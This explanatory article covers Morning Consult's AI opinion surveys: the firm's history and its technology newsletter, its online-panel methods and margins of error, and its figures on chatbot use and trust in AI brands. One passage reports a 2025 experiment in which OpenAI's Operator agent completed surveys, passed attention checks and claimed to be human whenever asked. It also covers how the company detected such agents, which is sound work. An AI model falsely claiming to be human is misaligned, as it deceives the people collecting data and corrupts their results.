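# Morning Consult's surveys of American opinion on artificial intelligence

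## The company, its kinds of survey and its former technology newsletter

Morning Consult is an American company that surveys people online and sells the results, mainly to large businesses. Since 2017 it has asked Americans about artificial intelligence (AI): whether they use it, how far they trust it and the companies behind it, and whether they want the government to regulate it. Advocates, trade groups and journalists cite the answers in policy debates, usually with a short phrase such as "a Morning Consult poll found". This phrase leaves out an important distinction, because it can refer to a subscription product, a poll the company ran for one of its own articles, or a poll an interested party paid for. The company also had a newsroom until June 2023, and its technology newsletter, Morning Consult Tech, devoted much of its coverage that spring to AI policy.

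### From a health newsletter to a data company

Michael Ramlet, the chief executive, started Morning Consult in college as an email newsletter on health care. Meghan McCarthy, then the editor in chief, described its beginnings to Roush (2016) in *How Morning Consult covers the intersection between policy and business*. The email combined the day's top business and political stories about the industry, and after Ramlet moved to Washington it spread quickly among health care executives. McCarthy, then a health reporter, read it because no other morning email covered more than one publication's work. In 2013 Ramlet proposed turning it into a business and covering other heavily regulated industries. The business started with $30,000.

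Sources give different founding years. Roush gives 2013, as does *Michael Ramlet*, Advertising Week's speaker biography of the chief executive. The company's funding announcement, Morning Consult (2021), gives 2014, and Axios' *Morning Consult valued at over $1 billion following new funding round* (2021) dates the $30,000 raised from friends and family to that year too. Adweek's *Easley Leaves The Hill for Morning Consult* dates the health briefing to 2009. These dates probably mark different events (the newsletter, the decision to build a business, and the launch of the company).

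The company has three co-founders: Ramlet; Alex Dulin, the chief technology officer; and Kyle Dropp, who ran the research division before becoming president in October 2020, according to Daily Research News' *Morning Consult Boosts Senior Leadership Team* (2020). In the early years, the news and polling operations helped each other. McCarthy told Roush that a weekly national poll on anything from the presidential race to bitcoin gave the reporters material that no competitor had.

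Morning Consult came to make its money from data. Investors put in $31 million in 2020, at a valuation of $306 million, and another $60 million in June 2021, at $1.01 billion. By then, the company said it had 360 full-time staff and revenue running at more than $100 million a year. Its announcement described "a global enterprise technology company" and did not mention the newsroom. The clients it listed included more than half of the Fortune 500 and four of the five largest technology companies. The firm therefore earns money from most of the biggest companies in an industry on which it surveys public trust. This is not evidence that its results are slanted, but readers of the trust figures should know about it.

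Growth since then looks slower than the company hoped. Axios reported in 2021 that Morning Consult had 20 million interviews and wanted 35 million by the end of that year, along with an expansion from 15 countries to 50. In January 2025 it had about 30 million interviews and covered a little over 40 countries, with some 15,000 new interviews a day, according to Daily Research News' *Senior Sales Appointments for Morning Consult* (2025). If the two counts measure the same thing, the company had not reached its 2021 targets three years after the deadline. In November 2024 it also released a suite of AI tools for clients, so it sells the technology it asks the public about.

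### Three kinds of survey

The company's main product is daily brand tracking. A tracking survey repeats the same question at regular intervals so that readers can compare the answers over time. Daily Research News' *Funds Give Unicorn Valuation for Morning Consult* (2021) reported that the flagship service, then called Brand Intelligence, tracked nearly 4,000 brands in 15 countries every day. The service is now called Morning Consult Intelligence, and it can include AI companies and chatbots as brands. Morning Consult sets the questions, because brands are comparable only if respondents answer the same questions about each. This also prevents a client from rewording a question to suit itself. Paying subscribers get the full series and the crosstabs, which break down each answer by group, such as age or party. Everyone else sees the figures that the company selects for its articles and reports,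 so the company decides which changes the public hears about.

Morning Consult also runs national polls for its own articles. It chooses the questions, pays for the polling and publishes the main results free. A typical poll, which led the company's technology newsletter on 4 May 2023, asked voters about state laws on social media, data privacy and children's safety online (Morning Consult, 2023). Majorities in both parties supported the state measures listed, and four in five voters backed efforts to protect children online. Most also held the federal government responsible for regulating the industry. Yet nearly two in three had heard little or nothing about state laws that limit the power of social media platforms to remove content. Such support is partly approval of the description the pollster has just given, and the same caution applies to many questions about AI bills.

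In a January 2016 staff note, printed in Roush (2016), McCarthy boasted that the outlet gave readers "completely open access" to its daily coverage. The company later built up Morning Consult Pro, a subscription service for its analysts' reports, so a free article may now be part of a longer document that only subscribers can read in full.

Commissioned polls are the most likely to appear in a lobbying campaign. An outside client pays for the poll and usually helps to design it. Daily Research News noted in 2020 that Dropp's research division handled such relationships with companies, media organisations and industry trade associations. The results ordinarily belong to the client, who may publish the whole questionnaire, a single favourable percentage in a press release, or nothing. A sponsor who wants a bill passed or stopped cannot dictate the answers, but can influence which questions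 are asked and which results are published. Morning Consult's name on a result is therefore much better evidence of sound interviewing than of a fair choice of questions.

Joint polls with news organisations fit this scheme badly. From the 2016 election campaign onwards, the company ran a weekly poll with Politico, the political news outlet, under both names. An outside organisation was involved, as in a commissioned poll, but it wanted a story to print and had no product or legislation of its own at stake. Such polls are closer to those the company ran for its own articles.

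A reader who has only a headline can start by looking for a sponsor's name. If there is none, it helps to check whether the company has asked the identical question before, because a single poll shows only how people answered that wording that week, not whether opinion has changed.

### Morning Consult Tech

Morning Consult started its technology newsletter as part of its expansion beyond health. Jonathan Easley, who had covered health policy for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, joined as health editor and then moved to start the technology section. Adweek's *Two New Hires for Morning Consult, Tech Vertical to Launch this Month* announced the move, but its date has not survived. It describes a company that had grown in six months to cover health, energy and finance. HuffPost later described a newsroom of eight full-time reporters that already had a technology briefing, and said that the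 company claimed 150,000 readers for its emails on all four subjects. By January 2016, after a year in which the editorial staff doubled, McCarthy had more than 15 reporters and editors. HuffPost's description therefore probably dates from the first half of 2015 or earlier, and the technology section's launch from 2014 or the first months of 2015.

By 2019 the newsletter had daily morning and afternoon editions. In January of that year Sam Sabin, who had been covering brands for the company, took over both editions and the technology policy beat, which covered "anything tech- and telecom-related in Washington" (Roush, 2019, *Morning Consult’s Sabin moving to new beat*).

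During the Biden administration, Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, carried a later job notice for the beat. The reporter would write a daily email for tens of thousands of subscribers, aimed at technology executives starting their day. The reporter would also use the company's own survey data to write analyses of topics such as what voters thought of the administration's technology policy and which technology giants were gaining or losing consumers' trust. The subjects listed in the notice included 5G networks, competition with China, state privacy bills, content moderation and online extremism, but not AI.

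Ahmed (2022), in *Morning Consult tech reporter Teale departs*, reported that Chris Teale had left in July 2022. Roush (2022), in *Morning Consult hires Dellinger as tech reporter*, reported that the company hired A.J. Dellinger, a freelance contributor to the Associated Press and Forbes, as its technology reporter in December. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before.

By the spring of 2023, much of the newsletter was about AI. Morning Consult's *Newsletter Archive* lists the headlines from 6 April to 10 May. Excluding the Sunday reviews, 12 of the 25 are about AI, and ten of those 12 concern government action or calls for it, such as the Commerce Department's request for comments on possible rules, Senator Chuck Schumer's early work on legislation, the G-7 ministers' agreement on "risk-based" regulation and President Biden's meeting with technology executives. The share of weekday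 issues led by AI rose from six of 17 in April to six of eight in May.

A headline names only the lead story, so the count is a rough measure, but the issues themselves support it. The weekly review of 7 May (Morning Consult, 2023) opened with two sections on AI, seven items in all, before covering company earnings. Seven of the ten stories that subscribers had read most that week were about AI, up from five of ten in the issue of 23 April (Morning Consult, 2023). The newsletter still covered older subjects. The issue of 10 May (Morning Consult, 2023) led with the news that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would testify to a Senate subcommittee, but it had as many items on social media as on AI.

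The newsletter in these issues was mostly short summaries of reporting by Bloomberg, Reuters, The New York Times and others, with little polling. Only one of the ten most-read stories on 7 May was the company's own, Dellinger's article on the poll about state laws, and none of the ten on 23 April was. The 7 May issue also included opinion, opening with a column that predicted film scripts written by AI would be bad. A citation of Morning Consult Tech therefore usually refers to another outlet's reporting and only occasionally to a survey.

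### The closure and what followed

In June 2023 the company closed its newsroom and laid off seven people, Talking Biz News reported. A year-end list of media layoffs by Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, includes the same seven and "dozens" of earlier layoffs at Morning Consult in January, but does not separate journalists from other staff. The newsroom had covered technology, sports business, politics and branding.

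A spokeswoman told Talking Biz News that the business depended on survey technology and services for clients, and that "we are unifying and scaling our analyst team" for that reason. The company offered some of the journalists places on that team. It was explaining its own layoffs and did not mention cost, although news organisations across the country were cutting jobs that year. But the explanation matches how the company had presented itself to investors two years earlier.

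It is unclear when Morning Consult Tech sent its last issue. The archive's list ends at 10 May 2023, but it contains exactly thirty issues, which suggests that the page showed only the latest thirty when it was saved. The newsletter may well have continued until the newsroom closed. At least one other briefing seems to have ended then. The report of the closure quotes Matthew Kendrick, a geopolitics reporter, telling readers on LinkedIn that his newsletter was over, though it places him at a different company, Morning Brew, apparently by mistake.

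Morning Consult did not replace the newsletter with another daily one on technology. Its analysts now write up the surveys in free articles and in reports for subscribers to Morning Consult Pro, and a weekly email, Our Best Intel, collects highlights. A later sign-up page offers briefings on politics, elections and the youngest generations, as well as a weekday evening email of the company's own charts and data. For AI, the company offers an alert about once a week. The alert contains data and analysis from Morning Consult, which sells the polls, whereas the former newsletter gave subscribers a free daily digest of other people's reporting on AI policy, with an occasional poll.

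## How the surveys are made and how accurate they are

Morning Consult buys interviews with people who have already joined other companies' survey panels, rather than picking Americans at random. Because people opt in, nobody knows what chance any particular adult had of taking part, which makes this a nonprobability sample. Most doubts about the accuracy of its AI figures are about this sampling method.

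### From recruitment to a published percentage

According to Morning Consult's *About Our Data*, the company's software connects to a network of panel providers that reaches tens of millions of adults around the world, and bidding algorithms automatically buy interviews from the providers. The company says this cuts costs and fieldwork time. The document does not name the providers, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the mix of panels changed between one round of a repeated survey and the next.

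Morning Consult uses quota sampling, which means it accepts respondents until each group reaches a set number. It defines the groups by age, gender, education and sometimes language, and fills more than 600 of them a day across all the countries it surveys. Quotas make the sample resemble the population on those traits, but they don't correct for other differences between the people in a group who join survey panels and those who don't.

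Morning Consult also tries to screen out cheats and careless respondents. It uses a secure link and a digital fingerprint of each respondent's device to stop anyone from taking the survey twice, and other tools to check the respondent's internet address and location. Attention checks during the interview catch people who are not reading, for instance by asking how often they do something impossible. Afterwards, software looks for suspicious patterns in the answers. The company does not say what share of interviews it discards.

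Morning Consult then weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. For *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), an April survey of 2,203 adults about AI, the company weighted on five single traits (age, gender, race, education and region) and two combinations, gender with age and race with education. Combining gender with age ensures, for example, that young women make up the right share of the sample, and not only women and young people separately. Morning Consult's earlier poll for Stevens Institute of Technology, *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), used only the five single traits.

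Morning Consult weights its responses by raking, a method many pollsters use. As the Pew Research Center explains it, the pollster first adjusts the weights until the balance of men and women matches the population, then does the same for education. The second adjustment may upset the first, so the pollster repeats the process until every trait matches at once. Morning Consult (2024) says its population figures come mostly from Census Bureau surveys.

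In an invented example, a pollster interviews 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates in a country where 40% of adults are graduates. Of these, 300 graduates and 150 non-graduates use AI, so the unweighted figure is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. To match the population, the pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.8 and each non-graduate a weight of 1.2. The weighted number of users is 300 × 0.8 + 150 × 1.2 = 420, so the published figure is 42%. Morning Consult counts the answer of the woman who does not trust AI in the same way, by adding up the weights of everyone who agreed with her and dividing by the total weight.

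Morning Consult weights its election polls by past vote but does not do so for its AI polls, and weighting can correct only the traits it includes. After weighting, 43% of the April 2023 sample said they had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 31% for Donald Trump. Among those who reported a vote, Biden led by 16 points, compared with his actual margin of about 4.5. The sample also had too many voters. Only 28% said they had not voted in the 2022 House elections, when more than half of adults did not vote. Some people misremember or exaggerate their voting, so these figures do not measure the bias exactly, but the sample appears to lean Democratic and to be unusually engaged in politics.

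How much it matters that a sample's past vote differs from the real election result depends on the question. In one poll, 59% of Biden voters had not used any AI application in the past month, against 75% of Trump voters. Rebalancing the two groups to match the real result would raise the overall share of non-users, 67%, by less than a point. The change would be larger on a question that divides the parties more sharply. Morning Consult says that weighting by past vote may be necessary when a survey measures political opinions and unnecessary when it measures customer satisfaction. Questions about whether the government should regulate AI seem to measure political opinions.

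### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range of chance variation around a survey percentage, usually at 95% confidence. The standard formula is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. If a pollster drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would give a result within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters use that value for the survey as a whole. For 2,203 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,203), or 2.1 percentage points. For 1,048, it is 3.0 points.

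Unequal weights widen the margin of error, because a result that depends heavily on a few people varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. In the invented example above it is 1.04, which barely widens the margin. Morning Consult reported a design effect of 1.38 for a September 2024 poll of 1,699 likely voters in Pennsylvania. That poll was as precise as one with about 1,230 equally weighted respondents (1,699 / 1.38), so its margin grows from 2.4 points to 2.8.

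Morning Consult's published margins of error for its AI polls leave out the uncertainty added by weighting. For a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) gives an "unweighted" margin of 2.5 percentage points, which matches the simple formula based only on sample size. Other pollsters report larger margins than this formula gives. AP-NORC (2026), which uses a probability sample (one drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population), reported 4.1 points for 1,036 adults, where the formula gives 3.0. YouGov (2025), another online pollster, reported 3.9 points for 1,122 adults, where the formula gives 2.9. Comparing the published margins therefore makes Morning Consult's polls look more precise than they are.

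Margins of error are much wider for subgroups. The April 2023 tables include a row for 54 students, for whom the simple formula gives a margin of about 13 points. The 54 is a weighted count, so the number of students interviewed may have been smaller.

More fundamentally, the formula assumes random selection, which produces chance differences between sample and population that shrink at a known rate as the sample grows. In a nonprobability sample, part of the difference comes from who joins panels, and interviewing more people of the same kind does not remove it. NORC (2025), the research organisation that runs AP-NORC's panel, says there is "currently no statistically agreed upon approach" to estimating variance in such samples. A margin of 2 points on a Morning Consult poll is best read as a minimum. The margin also excludes errors that affect every kind of survey, such as misunderstood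 questions and untrue answers.

### The rise from 27% to 36%

Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reported that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all had risen from 27% in a wave labelled "Aug-25" to 36% in May 2026. For the later survey, the company interviewed 1,048 adults, all on 6 May. The report gives no margin of error for either figure and no sample size for the earlier one.

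The margin of error for the difference between two separate samples combines the uncertainty of both: 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). If each wave had 1,048 respondents, the margin is 4.0 points, which is smaller than the 9-point rise.

The earlier sample was probably larger. Morning Consult's *AI Skeptics* (2025), published on 25 August, gives the same 27%, and its charts cite a survey of 2,208 adults from 16 to 18 May. "Aug-25" is therefore probably the publication date, in which case the rise took a full year instead of nine months. With 2,208 respondents in the first wave, chance could explain a gap of up to about 3.4 points. This increases to 4.0 if the Pennsylvania design effect is applied to both waves, and to about 4.6 with the larger adjustment implied by AP-NORC's margin. The nine-point rise is well above all three figures.

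Chance is a poor explanation for the 9-point change, but opinion may not have moved by exactly that much. A different mix of panels could have shifted the result. The questionnaire could have too, because the 2025 survey also asked about businesses' handling of personal data, and earlier questions can affect later answers. The best support for a real change comes from Gallup (2026), which asks a different question and found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

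### What research has found about opt-in samples

The most detailed test of whether weighting can correct samples like these is now old. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy used more than 30,000 interviews that three panel companies supplied to Pew in the summer of 2016. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and other surveys, on subjects such as voting, smoking and household size. They then drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each in 14 ways.

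Before weighting, the answers missed the benchmarks by 8.4 points on average. Raking on demographic traits, which is roughly what Morning Consult does in its AI polls, reduced the average error to 7.7 points. Adding political traits such as party and voter registration reduced it to 6.3, and the best method reduced it to 6. Larger samples gave more consistent answers but hardly more accurate ones. With raking on both sets of traits, the average error was 6.3 points at both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews.

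The errors varied widely around these averages. Before weighting, half of the estimates were off by less than 4 points, but the estimate for voting in 2014 was off by 32 points and the one for tablet use by 20. It would be wrong to assume a 6-point error in every Morning Consult result, especially since panels and fraud checks have changed since 2016. But the choice of weighting traits affected accuracy far more than the statistical method did, and Morning Consult's AI polls still use the shorter list of traits.

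False answers are a separate problem, because panel members usually earn rewards for finishing surveys and some will answer at random. These answers distort small percentages most. In a survey of 1,000 people, 50 might tick yes or no at random. If 2% of the 950 honest respondents do something, 19 of them say yes, but so do about 25 of the random respondents, and the published figure is 4.4%. If half of the honest respondents do it, the published figure is still about 50%. In April 2023, only 5% of Morning Consult's sample said they used AI several times a day, and a few careless respondents could inflate a figure that small.

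AI programs can now take surveys. Martherus's *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Morning Consult had Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, complete a survey 100 times. Operator passed every attention check, ignored traps that hide an answer or instruction from people, and claimed to be human whenever asked. Other signs showed that it was an AI. It could write code in Fortran, an old programming language, and it named plain vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream 96% of the time. It also pasted its text instead of typing and connected from data centres.

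Martherus then searched a month of the company's surveys for these signs and found them in about one in 10,000 interviews. At that rate, a typical poll of 2,200 people would contain no such interviews. Existing checks had already removed more than 90% of the interviews with these signs. This is reassuring about Operator in 2025, but the search could find only agents that behaved like Operator, the company was examining its own product, and agents have become much more capable since.

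### Why estimates of AI use are especially exposed

Morning Consult surveys people online, so its samples exclude adults without internet access, hardly any of whom use chatbots. If these adults are 5% of the population and 47% of all adults use chatbots, a survey would put the figure at 49%. Panel members may also differ from other internet users of the same age and education. A 70-year-old who answers surveys on her phone is more likely to have tried a chatbot than one who only emails her grandchildren, and weighting by age does not correct for this difference.

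Both effects would make AI use look too high, but the sample's incomes may make it look too low. In the April 2023 poll, 52% of the weighted sample reported household incomes under $50,000 and only 17% reported $100,000 or more, although the median American household earned about $75,000. Morning Consult typically does not weight on income, because a single survey question measures it less accurately than the government's many questions do. Some respondents may have understated their incomes. But 76% of the lowest income group had not used AI in the past month, compared with 48% of the highest. If the three income groups had been equal in size, the share of non-users would have dropped from 67% to about 62%. The net bias could be in either direction.

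Online pollsters also disagree. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found in early September 2025 that 59% of adults had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found in August that only 51% had ever used one. The share who used a chatbot in the past month can't exceed the share who have ever used one, and the polls were too close together for growth to explain the gap, so at least one figure is wrong by several points. An estimate of AI use from a single online poll is therefore less reliable than a trend from the same pollster.

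### The company's accuracy record

Morning Consult defends its accuracy by saying that it continually compares its data with large government surveys. As an example, it cites self-reported vaccination, which it checked against official rates. This is the right kind of test, but the company chooses which comparisons to show, and Pew's results suggest that a sample can be accurate on one subject and far off on another. Morning Consult's results on opinions about AI can't be checked this way because there are no official figures for them.

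Morning Consult's *The World's Most Advanced, Always-On Survey Engine* claims that "independent analyses" show the company's measures to be the strongest early signal of brand performance, and that the Federal Reserve and other policymakers rely on its data. It does not name the analyses. Even a good forecasting record would not establish what percentage of Americans trust AI, because a measure can predict sales well by moving in the right direction while its level is wrong.

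Morning Consult's election polls give mixed evidence of its accuracy. Its September 2024 poll in Pennsylvania put Kamala Harris 2 points ahead, but Trump won the state by just under 2. That error of nearly 4 points on the lead is within the range of chance, and voters had seven weeks to change their minds. In March 2026, Silver Bulletin (2026), Nate Silver's election site, listed Morning Consult among the pollsters showing Democrats 2 to 4 points ahead for Congress, while others had them 8 ahead. Morning Consult's *Tracking the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) gave them a 3-point lead by July, with 12% of voters undecided. Kondik (2026), in *Commentary By Kyle Kondik*, called November's result a "wipeout" for the president's party. That fits the larger leads better, but a fair test would compare each company's final poll with the national vote.

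Silver's ratings cover more than 500 pollsters. Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026) reported that the top three in January 2026 were The Washington Post, Marquette University and a partnership of The New York Times and Siena. Morning Consult was not among them, but it could still rank anywhere below third. A high rating would apply only partly to its AI surveys, because Morning Consult weights its election polls by past vote, marital status and home ownership but does not weight its AI polls by these factors.

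### What the company discloses

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for survey researchers in the United States, expects all of them to follow its code, whether or not they are members, according to *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Participants in its voluntary disclosure scheme, described in AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, must publish the sponsor, the exact questions, the dates, the sample's source and supplier, any payment to respondents, the weighting and the quality checks. If a sample is nonprobability, they must say so explicitly, and they may give a margin of error only if they explain the model it is based on.

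Morning Consult discloses only some of its survey methods. The April 2023 document includes the questions, dates, sample size, traits used for weighting and 60 pages of crosstabs, which is more than many pollsters release. Its methodology note says that the interviews took place online, but not that respondents had opted in, which panels supplied them or what they were paid. It gives a margin of error of 2 points without explaining the assumptions behind it. The 2026 trust report discloses less, omitting both the margin of error and the traits used for weighting its survey of 1,048 adults. The full results of the May 2026 poll with the Washington AI Network are available only to accredited journalists who request them.

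It is unclear whether Morning Consult belongs to AAPOR's disclosure scheme, which is free to join and open to commercial firms. The company's main descriptions of its methods do not mention membership. Membership would show only that the company had agreed to disclose its methods, because AAPOR does not judge their quality.

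## What the surveys show about AI use and trust

About half of American adults used AI chatbots by April 2026, according to Morning Consult's tracking survey. The company's trust figures are harder to interpret. In its May 2026 *AI Trust Report*, the company reported that 63% of Americans distrust AI, but also that more people trust the average AI brand than distrust it. The two results come from different questions, and the brand result depends heavily on how many people have no opinion.

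### How many people use chatbots

Morning Consult began asking in May 2024 how often people use AI chatbots, according to its *Always On* (2025). That month, 31% said they used them. Laughlin reported that the share had reached 49% by April 2026, and that daily and weekly users accounted for most of the increase. The share rose by an average of about 0.8 points a month.

Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling, got the same number. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). About half of these users, or 24% of all adults, used one daily. Pew's panel also covers people without internet access at home, so the agreement is reassuring. The comparison is not exact, because Morning Consult asked about frequency and its figure is two months newer. At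 its average rate of growth, Morning Consult's figure would have been about 47% in February.

The two pollsters' figures were also close in 2024, when Pew found 33% in August. But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that the question has since changed. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once and stopped. The 2026 wording would probably have produced a lower figure in 2024, so chatbot use may have grown by more than the 16-point rise in Pew's figures.

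Surveys that asked other questions found very different levels of use. SSRS (2026), a survey firm, found in February 2026 that 52% of adults used a chatbot every week, more than Pew found using one at all that month. YouGov (2026) found, also in February, that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. AP-NORC (2026) put daily chatbot use at 11%, less than half of Pew's figure, although both use probability samples. AP-NORC was studying where people get information, so its respondents may not have counted using a chatbot to draft an email.

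In April 2023, 33% of adults told Morning Consult that they had used "any AI applications" in the past month. This figure is not comparable with the later chatbot series. The question gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as examples, but respondents could also count image generators or voice assistants. It also covered only the past month and came from a single poll outside the daily tracking. Joining the figure to the series would imply that use fell from 33% to 31% by May 2024, whereas use rose in surveys that kept their wording. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. Morning Consult found that daily ChatGPT use rose from about 8% in February 2023 to 17% two years later, although the 8% looks high beside Pew's 18% for people who had ever used it.

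Many people also use AI without opening a chatbot. Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reported that 58% of adults refer to the AI-written summaries above search results, and 10% read nothing else. Pew found a similar share, 60%, in February 2026. Morning Consult's figure seems to come from the same May 2025 survey as its earlier trust figures, in which 56% of adults trusted AI only a little or not at all. If so, at least 14% of adults (58 + 56 − 100) used the summaries despite having little or no trust in AI.

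### Trust in AI in general

Opinion of AI was already worsening when few people had tried a chatbot. Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey, commissioned polls on whether the positives of greater AI adoption in everyday life outweigh the negatives. The share who thought so fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in April 2023, when 36% saw more negatives and the rest were unsure, according to Morning Consult's *TECHPULSE 2023* (2023). It fell most, by 17 points, among people with degrees and those earning $100,000 or more, though the highest earners were still among the most positive, at 52%.

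More contact with AI does not explain that fall, because the share of respondents who thought they often interacted with it slipped from 36% to 34%. Two polls cannot show whether opinion changed before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Morning Consult also weighted the second poll on more traits, though this is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop.

The nine-point rise in complete distrust came from a question about how much people trust AI in general. Laughlin reports all the answers to that question. The wave labelled "Aug-25" probably dates from May 2025.

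| | A lot | Some | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aug-25" | 16% | 28% | 29% | 27% |
| May 2026 | 15% | 22% | 27% | 36% |

The company adds the last two columns and counts the total as distrust, which gives 56% in the earlier wave and 63% in 2026. But "a little" is a degree of trust, so someone arguing the opposite could add the first three columns and report that 64% of Americans trust AI at least a little. The rise in "not at all" is larger than chance would explain, and it is firmer evidence because it does not depend on how anyone classifies the people in between.

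Opinion changed mostly among people with mild views. The share who trusted AI a lot hardly changed, and the share who felt "very positively" about it stayed at 18%, but the share who felt somewhat positive fell from 26% to 19%. Overall, 44% felt positive and 27% felt negative in the earlier wave, compared with 37% for each in May 2026.

The published answers to the trust question add up to 100% without a "don't know", so people with no settled view seem to have had to choose a level of trust. When Morning Consult let the same respondents say they had no opinion on another question, 16% did so, and only 21% agreed that AI cannot be trusted for most tasks and should be avoided. Many of the 36% who do not trust AI "at all" evidently don't want to avoid it altogether.

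In YouGov's February poll, 58% trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. That 35% is close to the 37% who told Morning Consult that they trusted AI a lot or some.

People can find AI useful without trusting it. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, a separate study of 302 adults in May 2026, found that 67% considered AI tools helpful and empowering, but 53% leaned towards the view that the tools exploit their data. It also found that 41% said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. This seems to conflict with the rise in distrust, but the sample was small, and the company did not publish the share whose opinion had worsened.

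### Trust in AI brands

Morning Consult asks respondents whether they trust each of ten AI brands to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". They can also say they don't know. Its brand index averages net trust, the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it, across the ten brands. The index rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

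Laughlin gives detailed answers from March and April 2026 for nine of the ten brands. In the table below, trust combines "a lot" and "some", distrust combines "not much" and "not at all", and the last column shows the change in net trust over the year to April.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 |
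| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
| Perplexity AI | 20% | 12% | 68% | +8 | −5.4 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | +6 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek AI | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | −1.5 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | −5.5 |
| Average | 25% | 17% | 58% | +8 | |

For the average brand, 25% of adults say they trust it, 17% say they distrust it and 58% have no opinion, so net trust is 25 − 17 = +8. People with no opinion count as zero. Among the 42% with an opinion, about three people trust the brand for every two who distrust it.

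One report can show both majority distrust of AI and positive net trust in AI brands because many people who do not use AI have no opinion of particular brands. Take a retired teacher who does not trust AI at all but has heard only of Meta AI. On the general question, she is among the 63% who distrust AI. If she rated all ten brands, she would count against Meta AI and have no opinion of the other nine, so most of her distrust would not show up in the index. The share with no opinion of any given brand is about 20 points higher among adults who do not use AI, so the brand figures lean towards the views of users.

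Answers also depend on whom or what people are asked to trust. When Morning Consult asked whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14. People may distrust an industry but still trust a product they use every day.

The index also mixes companies with products. It represents Google and Microsoft by their products, but includes OpenAI itself, at +9, rather than its much better-known chatbot, ChatGPT, at +18. Replacing OpenAI with ChatGPT would raise the index by almost a point even if no one's opinion changed. The starting value of 6.2 also calls for some caution, because Morning Consult added DeepSeek to its tracking only in late January 2025.

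The index of trust in AI brands was lower in April 2026 than in October 2025 but higher than in January 2025, so whether trust is "declining", as the report puts it, depends on the starting month. Over the year to April, trust in the ten brands fell by an average of 1.4 points. It fell for seven of them and rose for Gemini, Anthropic and Apple Intelligence (the brand missing from the table). Excluding Gemini, the average fall was 2.2 points.

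Gemini's gain may be partly due to Google's search engine. In a 2026 briefing, *Our Best Intel*, Morning Consult found that people associated Gemini most with quick answers and looking things up, tasks for which many already relied on Google. Net trust in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from slightly positive to slightly negative. This was the largest fall, but only 0.1 points larger than Perplexity's, and four in five adults still had no opinion of xAI.

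### Distrust among people who know the brand

To compare famous brands with obscure ones, Morning Consult also calculates awareness-adjusted distrust, the share of people who distrust a brand among those who have heard of it. Among all adults, 11% say they distrust xAI, but the adjusted figure is 37%, the fifth highest of 3,198 brands. This implies that about 30% of adults have heard of the company (11% / 0.37).

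AI brands have an average awareness-adjusted distrust of 25.5%, the tenth highest of the 198 categories with at least four tracked brands. Tobacco ranks first at 32.2%. Hard seltzers rank just above AI at 25.8%, and social media ranks just below at 25.4%. A rise of 1.5 points would have moved AI up to sixth.

The ranking is the report's best evidence that AI has an unusual reputation problem, because it uses the same question for every industry. Even so, only about a quarter of the people who know a typical AI brand distrust it. The ranking is also based only on distrust, so Meta AI is among the 55 most distrusted brands even though more adults trust it than distrust it.

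### Who trusts AI brands

In the report's figures for March and April 2026, net trust varies most by income, from 7.8 among people earning under $50,000 to 23.7 among those earning $100,000 or more. It is higher among men (15.6) than women (8.7), and higher among Republicans (18.8) than Democrats (10.9) or independents (5.9). If the tracking samples contain as many low earners as the April 2023 poll did, the national figure may be slightly too low.

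These figures don't match the index. The group table gives 11.7 for all respondents, while the index gives 8.5 for April. The group table also includes March, but that can't explain the gap, because March would have had to reach 14.9, well above the October peak, for the two months to average 11.7. The nine-brand table covers the same two months and gives about +8.

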